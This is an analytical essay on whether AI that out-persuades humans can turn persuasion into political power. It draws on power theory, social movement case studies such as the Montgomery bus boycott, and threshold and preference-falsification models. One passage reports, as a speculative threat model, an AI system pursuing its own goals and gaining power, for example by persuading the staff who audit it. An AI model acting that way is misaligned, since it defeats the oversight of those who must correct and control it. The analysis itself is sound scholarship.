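# Whether persuasive AI yields real power without organization, resources and political opportunity

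## The question and the concepts it needs

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that leading AI models changed people's opinions in text conversation more than elite competitive debaters or professional canvassers did. The models moved opinion 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters. The paper describes elections, policy disputes and fundraising as contests of persuasion, in which power and resources go to whoever persuades best. If so, an AI system that wins such contests should bring power to its users, its makers or itself.

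But popular causes often lose. Matsusaka (2025) notes that in direct comparisons of American policies with public opinion, policy matches the majority's preference only about half the time. Opinion could still have tipped some of those decisions, but majority support clearly does not guarantee the outcome. Agreement does not reliably produce action either. The textbook chapter *Micromobilization* summarizes a 1987 study of the Dutch peace movement by Klandermans and Oegema. In their sample, 74% of people opposed the deployment of cruise missiles in the Netherlands, and 4% took part in a large demonstration against it.

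Movements that do draw large crowds into the streets have recently failed more often than they have succeeded. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, counted 96 new nonviolent campaigns between 2010 and 2019 that aimed to remove a government or win territorial independence, more than in any earlier decade since 1900. Fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions succeeded in that period, compared with as many as 65% in the 1990s. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab estimates that about 90% of movements demanding democracy, a narrower class, have been defeated since 2010.

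Winning evidently takes more than agreement. It may also take money, organizers, legal standing, allies inside institutions, force, or a moment when pressure can work. Whether persuasive AI yields power depends on which of these things it can supply, which it can make unnecessary, and which stay as scarce as before.

### Power, persuasion and mobilization

The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), started from an intuition: A has power over B insofar as A can get B to act in a way that B otherwise would not. Dahl turned this into a measure. Let p₁ be the probability that B does something when A tries to bring it about, and p₂ the probability that B does it when A does not try. The amount of A's power over B, for that action and that way of trying, is

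M = p₁ − p₂

In Dahl's example, a student has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If a polite request from the teacher leaves that chance unchanged, M is zero. If the teacher threatens to fail the student and the chance rises to 99 in 100, M is 0.98. Dahl calls the right to fail the student the base of the teacher's power, and the threat a means of exploiting it. He lists charm and charisma among a president's possible bases of power, along with patronage and the veto. Persuasiveness can therefore be a base of power, though only one of several.

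By this measure, every successful act of persuasion is power over the person persuaded. A chatbot that talks a stranger into giving a pound to charity has an M above zero, so persuasive AI clearly yields power in this sense. But the fear about AI concerns laws, elections, budgets and armies, where other people push back. Max Weber's definition, which Who Rules America's *Studying Power* sets beside Dahl's, covers such cases because it treats power as the chance of realizing one's will even against the resistance of others. Duration also matters, because a group that wins a law still needs influence over how officials carry it out and revise it. The sociologists and political scientists Hahrie Han, Elizabeth McKenna and Michelle Oyakawa make this point in an interview with Farrell (2021), saying that "policy without power is fragile". Power here therefore means the ability to bring about outcomes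 that others resist, and to keep doing so.

A definition of power based on resistance can cover persuasion that leaves nobody resisting. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, notes that an actor can exercise power by shaping other people's beliefs and preferences until they fit the actor's interests. This seems to be the most complete kind of power. Under Dahl's comparison, bringing about an outcome this way counts as power if people would have resisted it had nobody worked on their beliefs. But the persuader must convert the people who can block the outcome, and keep them converted.

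Persuasion means changing what people believe or prefer by communicating with them. Mobilization means getting people who already agree to act. A single conversation can do one without the other. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in an exploratory analysis that AI changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported a cause, and changed actions mostly among people who already did.

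### The steps between a message and power

For a campaign that works through the public, the path from a message to power has roughly eight steps:

1. The message reaches people.
2. They pay attention for long enough to take it in.
3. They change their beliefs or preferences.
4. Some of those who agree take action.
5. Someone coordinates the action, so that many people do the same thing at the same time or divide the work.
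6. People keep acting after the first occasion.
7. Their action gives the campaign leverage over a decision-maker, someone able to grant or refuse what it wants.
8. The campaign keeps what it won.

Experiments on AI persuasion mostly measure changes in belief, and recently some actions, among people whom researchers have recruited and paid. Outside a study, a persuader must first reach people. Walgrave and Klandermans (2010) point out that in the Dutch research, only people the movement had targeted joined the event. A persuader must also hold people's attention, which *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) calls a "critical bottleneck" because long, information-dense conversations shift opinion most and it is unclear how many people would sit through them voluntarily.

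Coordinating and sustaining action depend on organizational infrastructure: the staff, local groups, membership ties, routines and leadership that let many people act together repeatedly. Han, McKenna and Oyakawa told Farrell that the commitment a group needs when opponents challenge it "cannot be constructed overnight or manufactured through marketing". One of their cases comes from Arizona, where allied immigrant rights groups had already spent ten years organizing by the time of the 2020 election. Case studies like this show how patient organizing can work. They are weaker evidence that no faster method could, and AI agents might provide one.

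Leverage depends partly on people the campaign does not control. *Prisms of the People*, a presentation of the research in Han, McKenna and Oyakawa's book (2021), includes a table from Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) that compares policy disputes by which side had more of each resource. The side with more high-level government allies won on 78% of issues, and the side with more mid-level allies won on 60%. Some officials may have joined the side that was going to win anyway, so the figures do not isolate the effect of having allies. They do fit the broader idea of political opportunity, which means features of the political setting that make a challenge more likely to succeed, such as divided elites, allies in office or weak repression. Chenoweth gives the example of Serbia in 2000, where security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators and the government lost one of the groups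 it relied on.

A campaign that gets that far can still lose control of the outcome. Protest coalitions often agree on what they oppose but disagree about what should replace it. IGCC's *Protest and Change in an Undemocratic Moment* warns that this disagreement lets more hierarchical and coherent actors, including the military, take power.

Someone who can directly persuade a minister, a judge or a chief executive may not need a crowd, but access to that person is scarce. In Skaperdas and Vaidya's (2023) model of this kind of persuasion, interest groups lobby government and policy moves away from what the majority wants.

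### Complements, substitutes and bottlenecks

Two inputs are complements when each makes the other more productive, so that either alone achieves little. An input is a substitute for another when it can take the other's place. A bottleneck is the scarcest necessary input, and it limits the result no matter how much of the other inputs is added.

An invented example shows how much turns on these distinctions. A campaign has persuaded 10,000 people, all of them willing to volunteer. It has 40 organizers, and each can coordinate 50 people. Nobody takes part without an organizer, so

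participants = the smaller of (willing volunteers) and (organizers × people each can coordinate)

The 40 organizers can each coordinate 50 people, so only 2,000 of the 10,000 willing volunteers take part. If a brilliant persuader doubles the number of willing volunteers to 20,000, participation stays at 2,000. Doubling the number of organizers to 80 raises participation to 4,000. Now suppose software lets each of the original 40 organizers coordinate 500 people. Capacity rises to 20,000, and all 10,000 original volunteers take part. Persuasion is then the bottleneck again, because each newly willing person adds a participant until the total reaches 20,000.

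AI could raise that capacity by complementing the organizers, so that each can handle more people, or by substituting for them and doing the organizing itself. Substitution requires an AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software, accounts, money or other people. Even if participation were the same either way, control might differ. Forty human organizers can quit, leak or refuse an instruction, and a leader who replaces them with obedient software no longer needs to keep their support.

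The rule that nobody participates without an organizer is strict, and real campaigns are probably looser. Some volunteers turn up unprompted or bring their friends. Suppose instead that participation grows with the square root of each input, starting from the same 2,000:

participants = 2,000 × √(willing ÷ 10,000) × √(capacity ÷ 2,000)

Under this rule, more persuasion always increases participation, but by shrinking amounts. The first 10,000 additional volunteers add 828 participants, the next 10,000 add 636, and the next 10,000 add 536. The square root is an arbitrary choice, but any rule with diminishing returns behaves similarly.

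| Change from the starting point | Participants, strict case | Participants, partial replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Twice the willing volunteers | 2,000 | 2,828 |
| Twice the organizers | 4,000 | 2,828 |
| Twice both | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Software that multiplies each organizer's capacity by ten | 10,000 | 6,325 |

The fourth row of figures shows why it is hard to tell from history alone which of the two cases holds. A campaign that doubles both its support and its organization ends up with 4,000 participants under either rule. Famous movements tended to have plenty of both, so their success is compatible with either account. The informative observations come from places where only one input changed. The cleanest test would randomly assign towns to receive more persuasion, more organizers, both or neither. If organizers are the strict bottleneck, towns with persuasion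 alone will have the same participation as towns with neither, and more volunteers will be left on lists with nobody to give them a task. If the inputs partly replace each other, persuasion alone will raise participation everywhere, though less where much persuasion has already taken place.

Even under the strict rule, persuasion has its full effect wherever organizers have time to spare, so a single positive test result from a well-staffed campaign proves little about a badly staffed one. Some persuaded people also become organizers, so a bottleneck that holds over a month may ease over several years, and a month-long experiment would miss that change.

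If demonstrators are a constant share of sympathizers, raising Dutch opposition to the missiles from 74% to 84% of the population would have raised attendance from 4% to about 4.5%. If the number of organizers or the reach of personal networks determined attendance, it would have stayed at 4%. Persuasion would have added few or no demonstrators, because most of the people who stayed away already opposed the missiles.

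### Three users of persuasive AI

The same gain in persuasion can be worth much more to one actor than to another, because they start with different complements, such as organization, resources and political opportunity. This matters for power concentration, which is a shift of control over major decisions to a very small group, a single person or an AI system.

A challenger is an actor outside established power, such as a protest group, a new party or an underfunded charity. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap and widely available persuasion could help grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. This is most plausible where a lack of skilled advocacy was holding them back. If a challenger has many supporters but few organizers, like the invented campaign, a better persuader would mainly add to the volunteers it cannot put to work.

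An incumbent already holds office, capital or command. A government or large company has staff, channels to the public, lawyers and sometimes police, all of which can make additional persuasion more useful. How much incumbents gain depends on whether AI adds to these resources or replaces them, and theoretical work supports both possibilities. In the model of Skaperdas and Vaidya, long-term investment in lobbying infrastructure widens the gap between policy and the majority's wishes, so having that infrastructure is an advantage. *Polarization by Design* (2025) treats AI as reducing the need for the broadcasting networks and costly ground operations that influence campaigns used to require. In its model, too, the gains go to elites who already hold power, because cheaper persuasion lets them reshape what the public wants. Both results follow from assumptions about how persuasion works, not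 from measurements of AI's effects.

The companies that supply the models are incumbents with an additional advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues observe that even if every campaign had equal access to the best system, its maker could tilt contests by deciding which positions the model will argue for.

An AI system acts for itself when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Bales distinguishes this from people using AI to seize power, and follows a common usage in writing on AI takeover, where "power" means whatever helps with a wide range of goals, such as money or control of technology. Dahl would call these things bases of power. An AI system could work fast and run as many copies, but it would begin without legal standing or property, and it would need people or machines to act for it in the physical world. Persuasion is one way to get that help, and the system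 might need to persuade only a few people it already reaches, such as the staff who audit it, a risk that Hackenburg and colleagues mention. The argument that Bales examines relies more on people having already built AI into economic and military systems, which would give it many of the complements before it had to persuade anyone. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require AI systems to gain extremely strong forms of power, and calls the case for expecting that speculative.

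## Social movement theory: why support alone seldom wins

Sociologists who study protest have argued for about fifty years over what a movement needs besides public support. Their evidence, mostly case studies, suggests which obstacles are likely to hold a movement back. The Montgomery bus boycott, one of the most closely studied cases, illustrates most of them.

Police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested Rosa Parks on December 1, 1955, after she refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. Four days later the city's Black residents stopped riding the buses, and stayed off them for more than a year. According to the King Institute's *Montgomery Bus Boycott*, a new organization, the Montgomery Improvement Association, coordinated the protest under its president, Martin Luther King Jr. The boycott ended in December 1956, after the US Supreme Court ruled segregation on public buses unconstitutional.

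### Resource mobilization

Black residents of Montgomery had resented the buses for years before the boycott began in December 1955, so resentment alone cannot explain its timing. McCarthy and Zald (1977) built a general theory from this kind of observation in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*. The leading American theories of the time treated shared grievances as a precondition for any movement, but McCarthy and Zald cited several studies that had found little or no connection between how deprived people were, or felt, and whether they took part in unrest. They proposed assuming that every society has enough discontent to support a movement, and asking instead who has the money, labor and organization to use it.

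One of their examples is the campaign for Medicare, the American public health insurance program for older people. The bill was already before Congress when the American Medical Association claimed that older people were not complaining about their care. A lobbying group created by the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, then organized older people to support the bill. Older people may well have needed help with medical costs, but they formed groups because an established organization brought them together.

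McCarthy and Zald distinguish persuasion from mobilization. They define a social movement as a set of preferences for change within a population. A social movement organization is a formal body that pursues the movement's goals, such as the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). Persuasion creates adherents, who share the movement's goals. Mobilization turns adherents into constituents, who give an organization time, money or other resources. An organization with a small budget has to choose between these tasks, and McCarthy and Zald warn that winning over bystanders may bring in no additional resources.

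McCarthy and Zald use the term "conscience constituents" for supporters who give to a cause from which they will gain nothing themselves, such as the white northern liberals who backed the southern civil rights movement. A movement of poor people may have no other source of money, since the people with the most to give usually have few grievances. But depending on them has a drawback. A 1986 study by Jenkins and Eckert found that elite money for the Black movement went mostly to moderate organizations, according to *Organizations, External Resources, and Professionalization*, an annotated reading list from the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

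"Resources" is a loose word, and Edwards and McCarthy (2007), in *Resources and Social Movement Mobilization*, divide it into five types.

| Type | What it covers | Example from Montgomery |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Legitimacy, solidarity and sympathetic support, which the giver can take back | Ministers of many denominations backed the boycott |
| Cultural | Knowledge of how to do things, such as running a meeting or holding a news conference | Organizers copied a carpool from an earlier boycott |
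| Social-organizational | Networks and organizations, including ones that people created for other purposes | Churches, and the new MIA |
| Human | Labor, skills, experience and leadership | Drivers, dispatchers, lawyers and veteran activists |
| Material | Money, premises and equipment | Collections, cars and station wagons |

The carpool drew on all five. Black taxi drivers had at first helped boycotters get to work, but *Bayard Rustin's diary* records that police began to harass and arrest the drivers on the second day. Rustin, an activist who had come to advise King, wrote in February 1956 that 42,000 people had stayed off the buses since December and that the organizers had set up 23 dispatch centers. The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *African Americans boycott buses for integration in Montgomery, Alabama, U.S., 1955-1956* puts the fleet at about 300 cars. The idea for the carpool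 came from T. J. Jemison, who had led a bus boycott in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, in 1953. According to the Equal Justice Initiative, Black churches served as pickup stations, many of them bought station wagons, and mass meetings in churches, held twice a week for the first few months, collected funds.

All of this let people who already opposed segregation keep getting to work, and without it many of them would probably have gone back to the buses. It didn't change anyone's mind about segregation. An AI model could have supplied some of the cultural resources, such as an explanation of how to run a dispatch system, but the cars and church halls had to come from people who owned them.

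McCarthy and Zald also distinguish supporters who meet each other from "isolated constituents", whom an organization reaches only by mail or through the media. They expected money from isolated constituents to be unstable, like spending on inessential consumer goods, rising and falling with people's mood and how much money they have. An organization that relies on them has to keep advertising to them. A chatbot that persuades people in private conversations likewise produces adherents who have not met one another. It could make the constant advertising much cheaper, but supporters would still lack ties to one another.

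These propositions are hypotheses, which McCarthy and Zald illustrated mainly with American organizations of the left. More resources also do not reliably bring victory. According to the Wisconsin list, Marshall Ganz's 2000 study examined two unions that tried to organize California farmworkers between 1959 and 1966. The union with more resources failed, and the United Farm Workers succeeded. Ganz attributes that success to better strategy, which came from leaders who were better informed and more motivated.

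### The free-rider problem

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people may not work for a goal even if they all share it. A movement usually seeks a collective good, which people enjoy whether or not they helped to obtain it, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others.

Suppose that 10,000 commuters would each gain $100 from a fare cut. Campaigning for it costs a commuter $20 in time and trouble. Each campaigner raises the chance of success by 0.005 percentage points, so the chance is 50% if all 10,000 take part. In that case each commuter can expect a gain of $50 for a cost of $20, and everyone comes out $30 ahead. But a commuter who decides alone whether to join will compare the $20 with the difference that one more campaigner makes to his or her own expected gain:

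0.00005 × $100 = $0.005

Each commuter can expect to gain half a cent from joining the campaign, so staying home is the better choice whatever the others do. If they all reason this way, there is no campaign. Persuasion about the merits of the fare cut barely helps, because convincing everyone that it is worth $200 only raises the expected gain to one cent.

Olson's best-known answer is the selective incentive, a benefit that only participants receive. In the example, it would have to be worth almost $20. Such incentives can be material, like the insurance that some unions offer their members, or social, like friendship and esteem. McCarthy and Zald call the social kind solidary incentives and think people receive them mainly by working together face to face. An organization can also make it easier to take part, as the carpool did for people who would otherwise have walked miles to work.

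Persuasion can do more if it changes what people care about. One more campaigner raises the other commuters' combined expected gains by about $50, so a commuter who values other people's gains at 40% of his or her own would join. So would anyone who felt that taking part was a duty worth $20, because the satisfaction of doing one's duty does not depend on affecting the result. AI persuaders that talk people into donating presumably appeal to motives like these, but such motives may not be strong enough to get people through a year without buses.

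In *Revisiting the U.S. Civil Rights Movement* (1999), the sociologist Doug McAdam argues that movements tend to grow when an existing community takes up the cause and its members risk losing their place in the community if they hold back. In Montgomery, for example, people could see whether a fellow churchgoer got on a bus. McAdam thinks rational-choice theorists have the process backward, because movements seldom recruit calculating outsiders by offering them rewards. On this account, a congregation already has a selective incentive because its members value belonging, while a campaign that persuades 10,000 strangers one at a time has to create one.

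### Political process theory

Resource mobilization theory is weaker at explaining when movements arise. Montgomery's churches also existed in 1935, but no boycott took place then. In *Political Process and the Development of Black Insurgency, 1930-1970*, McAdam (1999, first published 1982) explains the civil rights movement by a combination of political opportunities, organizations within the Black community, and a growing belief that collective action could succeed. In *Power in Movement*, Tarrow (2016) similarly argues that changing opportunities give people without resources a reason to protest, and that social networks and resonant symbols allow them to keep going.

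The opportunity had been building for decades. In *Revisiting*, McAdam starts with the decline of the cotton economy, which helped drive Black southerners north. They moved from states where few of them could vote to seven industrial states that often decided presidential elections. If Black voters had split their votes between the two main candidates in the opposite proportions, the Republican Thomas Dewey would have won in both 1944 and 1948.

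The Cold War added pressure from abroad. Franklin Roosevelt had large majorities and liberal views, yet stayed silent on racial questions. Harry Truman was politically weaker and had personal misgivings about race, but in 1948 he ordered the gradual desegregation of the armed forces. McAdam attributes the difference to competition with the Soviet Union, which used American racism in its propaganda. In December 1952 the federal government told the Supreme Court in *Brown v. Board of Education* that discrimination "furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills". The court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, the year before Parks's arrest.

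The organizations were churches, Black colleges and southern chapters of the NAACP. In a later essay, McAdam criticizes the usual account for treating the churches as if they had been waiting for a movement, when somebody had to turn congregations into political bodies. Observers had described the Black church as generally conservative, and in Mississippi many ministers still obstructed organizers well into the 1960s. In Montgomery, some of the pressure on ministers came from church members. Jo Ann Robinson, one of the boycott's initiators, writes in her memoir (excerpted by the National Humanities Center) that ministers who refused to lead might have lost members, because "the masses were ready".

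Persuasion mattered a great deal at this point, but only a few people were crucial to persuade. Facing South's *Montgomery Bus Boycott* (1981) describes how E. D. Nixon, an experienced local activist, posted bond for Parks, found a lawyer and called the community's leaders together. Nixon had heard King speak that July and persuaded the others to make him president of the MIA. A few conversations among leaders with congregations could accomplish what as many conversations with strangers could not.

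The third element, belief that change is possible, depends partly on communication and partly on events. The organizers first called for a one-day boycott, and decided to continue after seeing the buses run almost empty. Residents could also see the empty buses and learn from them that others would act, which they could not know just from agreeing with them.

It is unclear how much the boycott itself did to end segregation on the buses. In April 1956 the bus company, which was losing fares, announced that its drivers would stop enforcing segregation, but the city went to court and forced the company to continue. A federal lawsuit, *Browder v. Gayle*, ended the segregation. Lawyers for the movement had filed it on behalf of several Black women mistreated on the buses. The suit needed plaintiffs with legal standing, lawyers, and judges willing to apply the reasoning of *Brown* to buses, and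 it might have succeeded without a boycott. The boycott may have mattered more for what followed, since it produced a national leader and a model for other southern campaigns.

Political process theory has its own weakness, because a historian who knows that a movement succeeded can nearly always find an opportunity that preceded it. McAdam concedes that the three factors are little more than a static list, and adds that threats as well as opportunities can set off protest. He also insists that an opportunity has no effect until people interpret it as one. Communication therefore matters more than a simple reading of the theory suggests, although interpretation alone could not have created the northern Black vote.

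### Framing

Framing theory gives communication the most weight of any social movement theory. Framing means presenting a situation so that people see it as a problem they should act on. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) divides it into three tasks. Diagnostic framing identifies what is wrong and who is to blame, prognostic framing proposes a remedy and a plan, and motivational framing gives people reasons to take part. A movement has to get people to act as well as agree.

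Each task can go wrong. Klandermans and colleagues (1999) found that Dutch farmers blamed the European Union for their troubles but directed their anger at the Dutch government. Benford found that activists in the American nuclear disarmament movement who stressed how severe and urgent the danger was came to feel less able to do anything about it, and compensated by talking about duty. That fits Olson's argument, since a graver threat doesn't make one person's contribution more effective. An AI system that could test thousands of messages might find ways around such problems faster than activists do.

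Benford and Snow also count the speaker's credibility among the things that make a frame resonate. King spoke with the authority of a minister and, later, of a man whose house opponents had bombed. AI models lack such credentials and evidently still persuade many people, but most tests of their persuasiveness have not asked participants to risk their jobs.

Good framing does not protect a movement from force. The Chinese students who demonstrated in Beijing in 1989 expected the state to call them counterrevolutionaries, so they carefully presented their demands as reform, in keeping with traditional ideas of self-sacrifice and devotion to the community (Zuo and Benford 1995). The students won wide sympathy in the city, but the army crushed the protest.

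It is hard to say how much framing contributes where force does not decide the outcome. Benford (1997), a founder of the framing approach, complained that it lacked systematic empirical studies. Cress and Snow later compared 15 organizations of homeless people in American cities and found that clear diagnoses, clear remedies and a viable organization were among the conditions most consistently present where groups won concessions. Polletta (2026), in *Three misconceptions about social change*, cites a study of *Gasland*, a 2010 documentary attacking the gas-drilling method known as fracking. Local bans were more likely where environmental groups had organized screenings and demonstrations. Those groups may have chosen places already inclined to ban fracking, so the study does not prove that organizing made the difference. Both results would be expected if message and organization each make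 the other more effective.

### Large crowds and the capacity behind them

Digital communication has already made one part of mobilization much easier, so it is a useful precedent for AI. In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues that the size of a protest used to be a fair guide to the strength of the organization behind it. Before the 1963 March on Washington, organizers under Bayard Rustin had to arrange transport, food, sanitation and sound for about 250,000 people. An official who saw the crowd could infer that its organizers were capable of other things too.

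Social media later let movements gather comparable crowds in days or weeks. These movements skipped the tedious organizing work that builds trust and gives people practice in making decisions together. As a result, they often cannot change tactics or negotiate, because they have no accepted way of making decisions. Tufekci calls this "tactical freeze". The 2013 Gezi Park protests in Istanbul, which Tufekci observed, drew enormous crowds but had no leaders who could bargain for them.

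Tufekci distinguishes between a movement's ability to get its story heard, its ability to disrupt normal business, and its ability to threaten politicians at elections or change institutions. Persuasive AI most directly helps a movement get its story heard. If AI also makes petitions, letters and crowds easy to produce, officials who follow Tufekci's reasoning should take them less seriously. This would not apply to votes, which count the same however a campaign obtained them.

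Hahrie Han draws a related distinction between mobilizing and organizing in *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), a comparison of local chapters of two national associations. Mobilizing means getting as many people as possible to take an action, without changing them much. Organizing means developing people's skills, motivation and relationships so that they can take responsibility and recruit others. The chapters with the most active members did both, which gave them large numbers of participants as well as people who could lead the next campaign.

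A larger study of local Sierra Club groups by Andrews and colleagues (2010), summarized in the Wisconsin list, had compatible results. Groups with more committed activists and greater organizational capacity were more effective, though resources and favorable surroundings also mattered. The direction of causation is hard to tell from such comparisons, because a group that is already doing well attracts committed people.

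An AI agent could take over much of what Han calls mobilizing, such as reminders, sign-up lists and follow-up messages. It might also coach new leaders. But if it does the leaders' work for them, the campaign may run smoothly while its members learn little.

### Disruption without organization

Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward offer the strongest dissent. In *Poor People's Movements* (1977) they studied the American movements of unemployed people and industrial workers in the 1930s, and the civil rights and welfare rights movements after the Second World War. They concluded that poor people win concessions by disrupting institutions that depend on their cooperation, and that building formal membership organizations tends to hinder this.

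They argue that mass defiance is rare and that only large social dislocations make it possible. While it lasts, officials make concessions to restore order. Organizers meanwhile sign up members and draft constitutions, which takes people off the streets. The new organization comes to rely on officials for money and recognition, and moderates its behavior to keep both. Once the unrest fades, officials lose interest in the organization. Their best evidence comes from industrial workers. In the winter of 1936–37, strikers occupied General Motors plants when the union had enrolled only a minority of the workforce, and mass membership came after the strikers won.

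Other scholars have accepted part of this argument, and the finding that elite money went mostly to moderates supports the claim about dependence. But in *The Origins of the Civil Rights Movement* (1984), Aldon Morris showed that churches and local activist networks had organized boycotts and sit-ins that looked spontaneous. Montgomery fits Morris's account better than Piven and Cloward's, because a year-long disruption needs people to coordinate it, such as dispatchers. William Gamson and Emilie Schmeidler objected in 1984 that organizations differ and that some sustain defiance. Piven and Cloward replied that they opposed mass-membership bureaucracies, not looser networks of organizers. This concession narrowed the disagreement considerably, to questions of formality and timing.

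Very small groups can cause great disruption. Tarrow opens *Power in Movement* with the flotilla that sailed in May 2010 to challenge Israel's blockade of Gaza. Israeli forces boarded the ships and killed nine activists, protests followed in dozens of cities, and in late June Israel agreed to soften the blockade. Tarrow doubts it would have done so without the provocation. The activists had few people, but they had large boats and millions of dollars, mostly through a Turkish charity. They also depended on Israel's reaction, which they could provoke but not control.

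To disrupt an institution, people need leverage over it. Strikers can withhold labor that an employer needs, and the Black passengers who boycotted Montgomery's buses made up most of the company's customers. Unemployed people have no labor to withhold, so they have had to rely on blocking evictions or crowding relief offices. A persuader can convince people to use the leverage they have but cannot give them any. If AI systems take over work that employers now need people to do, strikes will be less effective, however many people support them.

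### What the theories jointly require

Taken together, these theories suggest that a challenger who has won the argument still needs most of the following:

1. Money, premises and equipment, or people willing to lend them.
2. People with time to spare and practical skills, including some who can lead.
3. Lasting ties among supporters, which give them reasons to take part and to keep doing so.
4. An accepted way to make decisions, change tactics and bargain.
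5. Something that opponents need and supporters can withhold, such as labor, purchases or votes.
6. An institution that is able to grant the demand and open to pressure, for instance a court or a divided government.
7. Some protection against repression, such as lawyers, bail money or security forces reluctant to act.

These requirements are called non-communicative because a movement can have excellent messages and still lack them. Communication helps to obtain nearly all of them, since fundraising appeals bring in money and conversation builds ties.

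The theories disagree about whether every item is necessary. McCarthy and Zald think collective action needs at least some organization, while Piven and Cloward think a formal one can waste the best opportunity a movement will have. Tufekci cares less about formality than about whether a movement can make decisions. McCarthy and Zald treat outside money as a main reason movements grow, while their critics think it tames them. The theories also disagree about where opportunities come from. Framing theorists think activists partly create them by changing how people see a situation.

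For persuasive AI, the disagreement over organization may matter most. If Piven and Cloward are right, a persuader who set off a short burst of mass defiance could win concessions with hardly any organization. Han and Tufekci would expect those gains to be hard to defend. Piven and Cloward also observed that officials often take concessions back once the unrest ends, but they doubted that a membership organization would have prevented it.

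## Coordination theory: when a message can be enough

Piven and Cloward's protesters won concessions with little formal organization, but something still had to get them to act at the same time. Coordination theory, which studies choices that depend on what people expect others to do, explains how a message could do that. It also provides the best theoretical case that communication alone can shift power. Soldiers, officials and citizens obey a government partly because each expects the others to keep obeying. Someone who changes those expectations might bring the government down without first getting money, members or weapons.

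### Thresholds and the pivotal few

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square, each deciding whether to join a riot. A person's threshold is the number of others who must have joined before they will. Someone with a threshold of 0 will riot even if nobody else has joined, and someone with a threshold of 99 waits for everybody else.

Suppose a crowd has one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, then the person with threshold 2 sees two and joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the window would still break, but nobody would join a lone rioter, and the riot would end with one participant. The two crowds are almost identical, so it would be a mistake to infer from the outcomes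 that only the first was full of radicals.

The general rule is short. If F(x) is the share of the crowd with thresholds of x or less, and r(t) is the share that has joined by time t, then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

and the riot stops growing when it reaches a share r for which F(r) = r. Less artificial crowds can be just as sensitive. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When their standard deviation, a measure of spread, was just under 12.2, about six people rioted. Just above that point, nearly all 100 did.

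A persuader's effect can depend far more on whose threshold changes than on how many thresholds change. The table starts with Granovetter's two crowds, then adds two attempts to restart the riot that stalled.

| Crowd | Thresholds | People who join |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | 100 |
| One threshold raised from 1 to 2 | 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 | 1 |
| Stalled crowd, after a persuader lowers 97 thresholds (3 to 99) by one each | 0, 2, 2, 2, 3 … 98 | 1 |
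| Stalled crowd, after a persuader lowers one threshold from 2 to 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | 100 |

A very slight change in the right person's mind brings out 99 more people, even though persuading 97 others achieves nothing. An AI system that talked privately with everyone in the square might identify that person better than any organizer could.

The AI would need very good information, though, because people may not know their own thresholds and the crowd keeps changing. Granovetter calculated that if crowds of 100 form at random in a city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%, about half of them will produce one rioter or none. When his simulations gave friends more influence than strangers, even the original crowd usually produced a single rioter instead of 100. The chain is also easy to sabotage, because the AI has to close every gap in it, while the police can stop it by detaining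 the one person with threshold 1.

Real crowds are probably less fragile, because people talk to one another. In the stalled crowd, the two people with threshold 2 could agree to join the riot together. Each would then see two others rioting, and the riot would grow to 100 people. In *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action*, the political scientist Michael Chwe modeled people who tell their thresholds to those they know. He concluded that the classic bandwagon models overstate fragility, because their extreme sensitivity to a few early thresholds depends heavily on assuming that communication never runs both ways. If so, persuading one pivotal person will less often start a cascade, and removing one will less often stop it.

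### Hidden opposition

Granovetter takes people's preferences as given. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, considers people who hide theirs. He calls this preference falsification, which means publicly expressing a political preference that differs from the one a person would express in a secret ballot. Like Olson's commuters, Kuran's citizens know that their choice will hardly affect the result. They weigh the rewards and punishments for taking a side, which depend on how many others take it, against the discomfort of misrepresenting themselves.

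A government can therefore have unanimous public support and still be close to collapse. In one of Kuran's examples, nobody opposes the government openly, and the tipping point is 20%. If people came to expect that 15% would oppose it openly, too few would find it worthwhile to join them, and open opposition would fall back to zero. If they expected 25%, opposition would grow until it included everyone. In another example, with less private discontent and weaker rewards for opposing the government, no change in expectations could start a revolution.

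Kuran's model distinguishes people's private preferences from their expectations about others, and a persuader might change either. A rise in private discontent can prepare the way for a revolution but cannot start one by itself. In one example, a fifth of the population wants the new order as strongly as possible, but nobody says so. An AI system that turned millions of people against a government might therefore have no visible effect for years and then a sudden one after some minor event, or it might have no effect at all.

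Kuran's main case is the Iranian revolution. In a September 1977 study, the CIA judged the Shah's position very secure. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted that it would succeed. That December his aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired. The Shah left Iran the following month.

Khomeini did much of this by communicating. He used strikes and demonstrations to convince people that nearly everyone opposed the Shah, and he appealed to soldiers, whose allegiance mattered more than civilians'. But people had to organize the strikes, and Kuran assumes throughout that a core of opposition already exists. The Shah also helped by loosening repression and then hesitating to use force.

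Events can set off a regime's collapse without anyone composing a message. In Petrograd in February 1917, food queues, 20,000 locked-out workers, idle soldiers and a Women's Day march happened to fill the streets at the same time, and the Tsar fell within four days. Inexperienced troops had replaced the regiments that normally guarded the capital, and they disintegrated as soon as they met the crowd.

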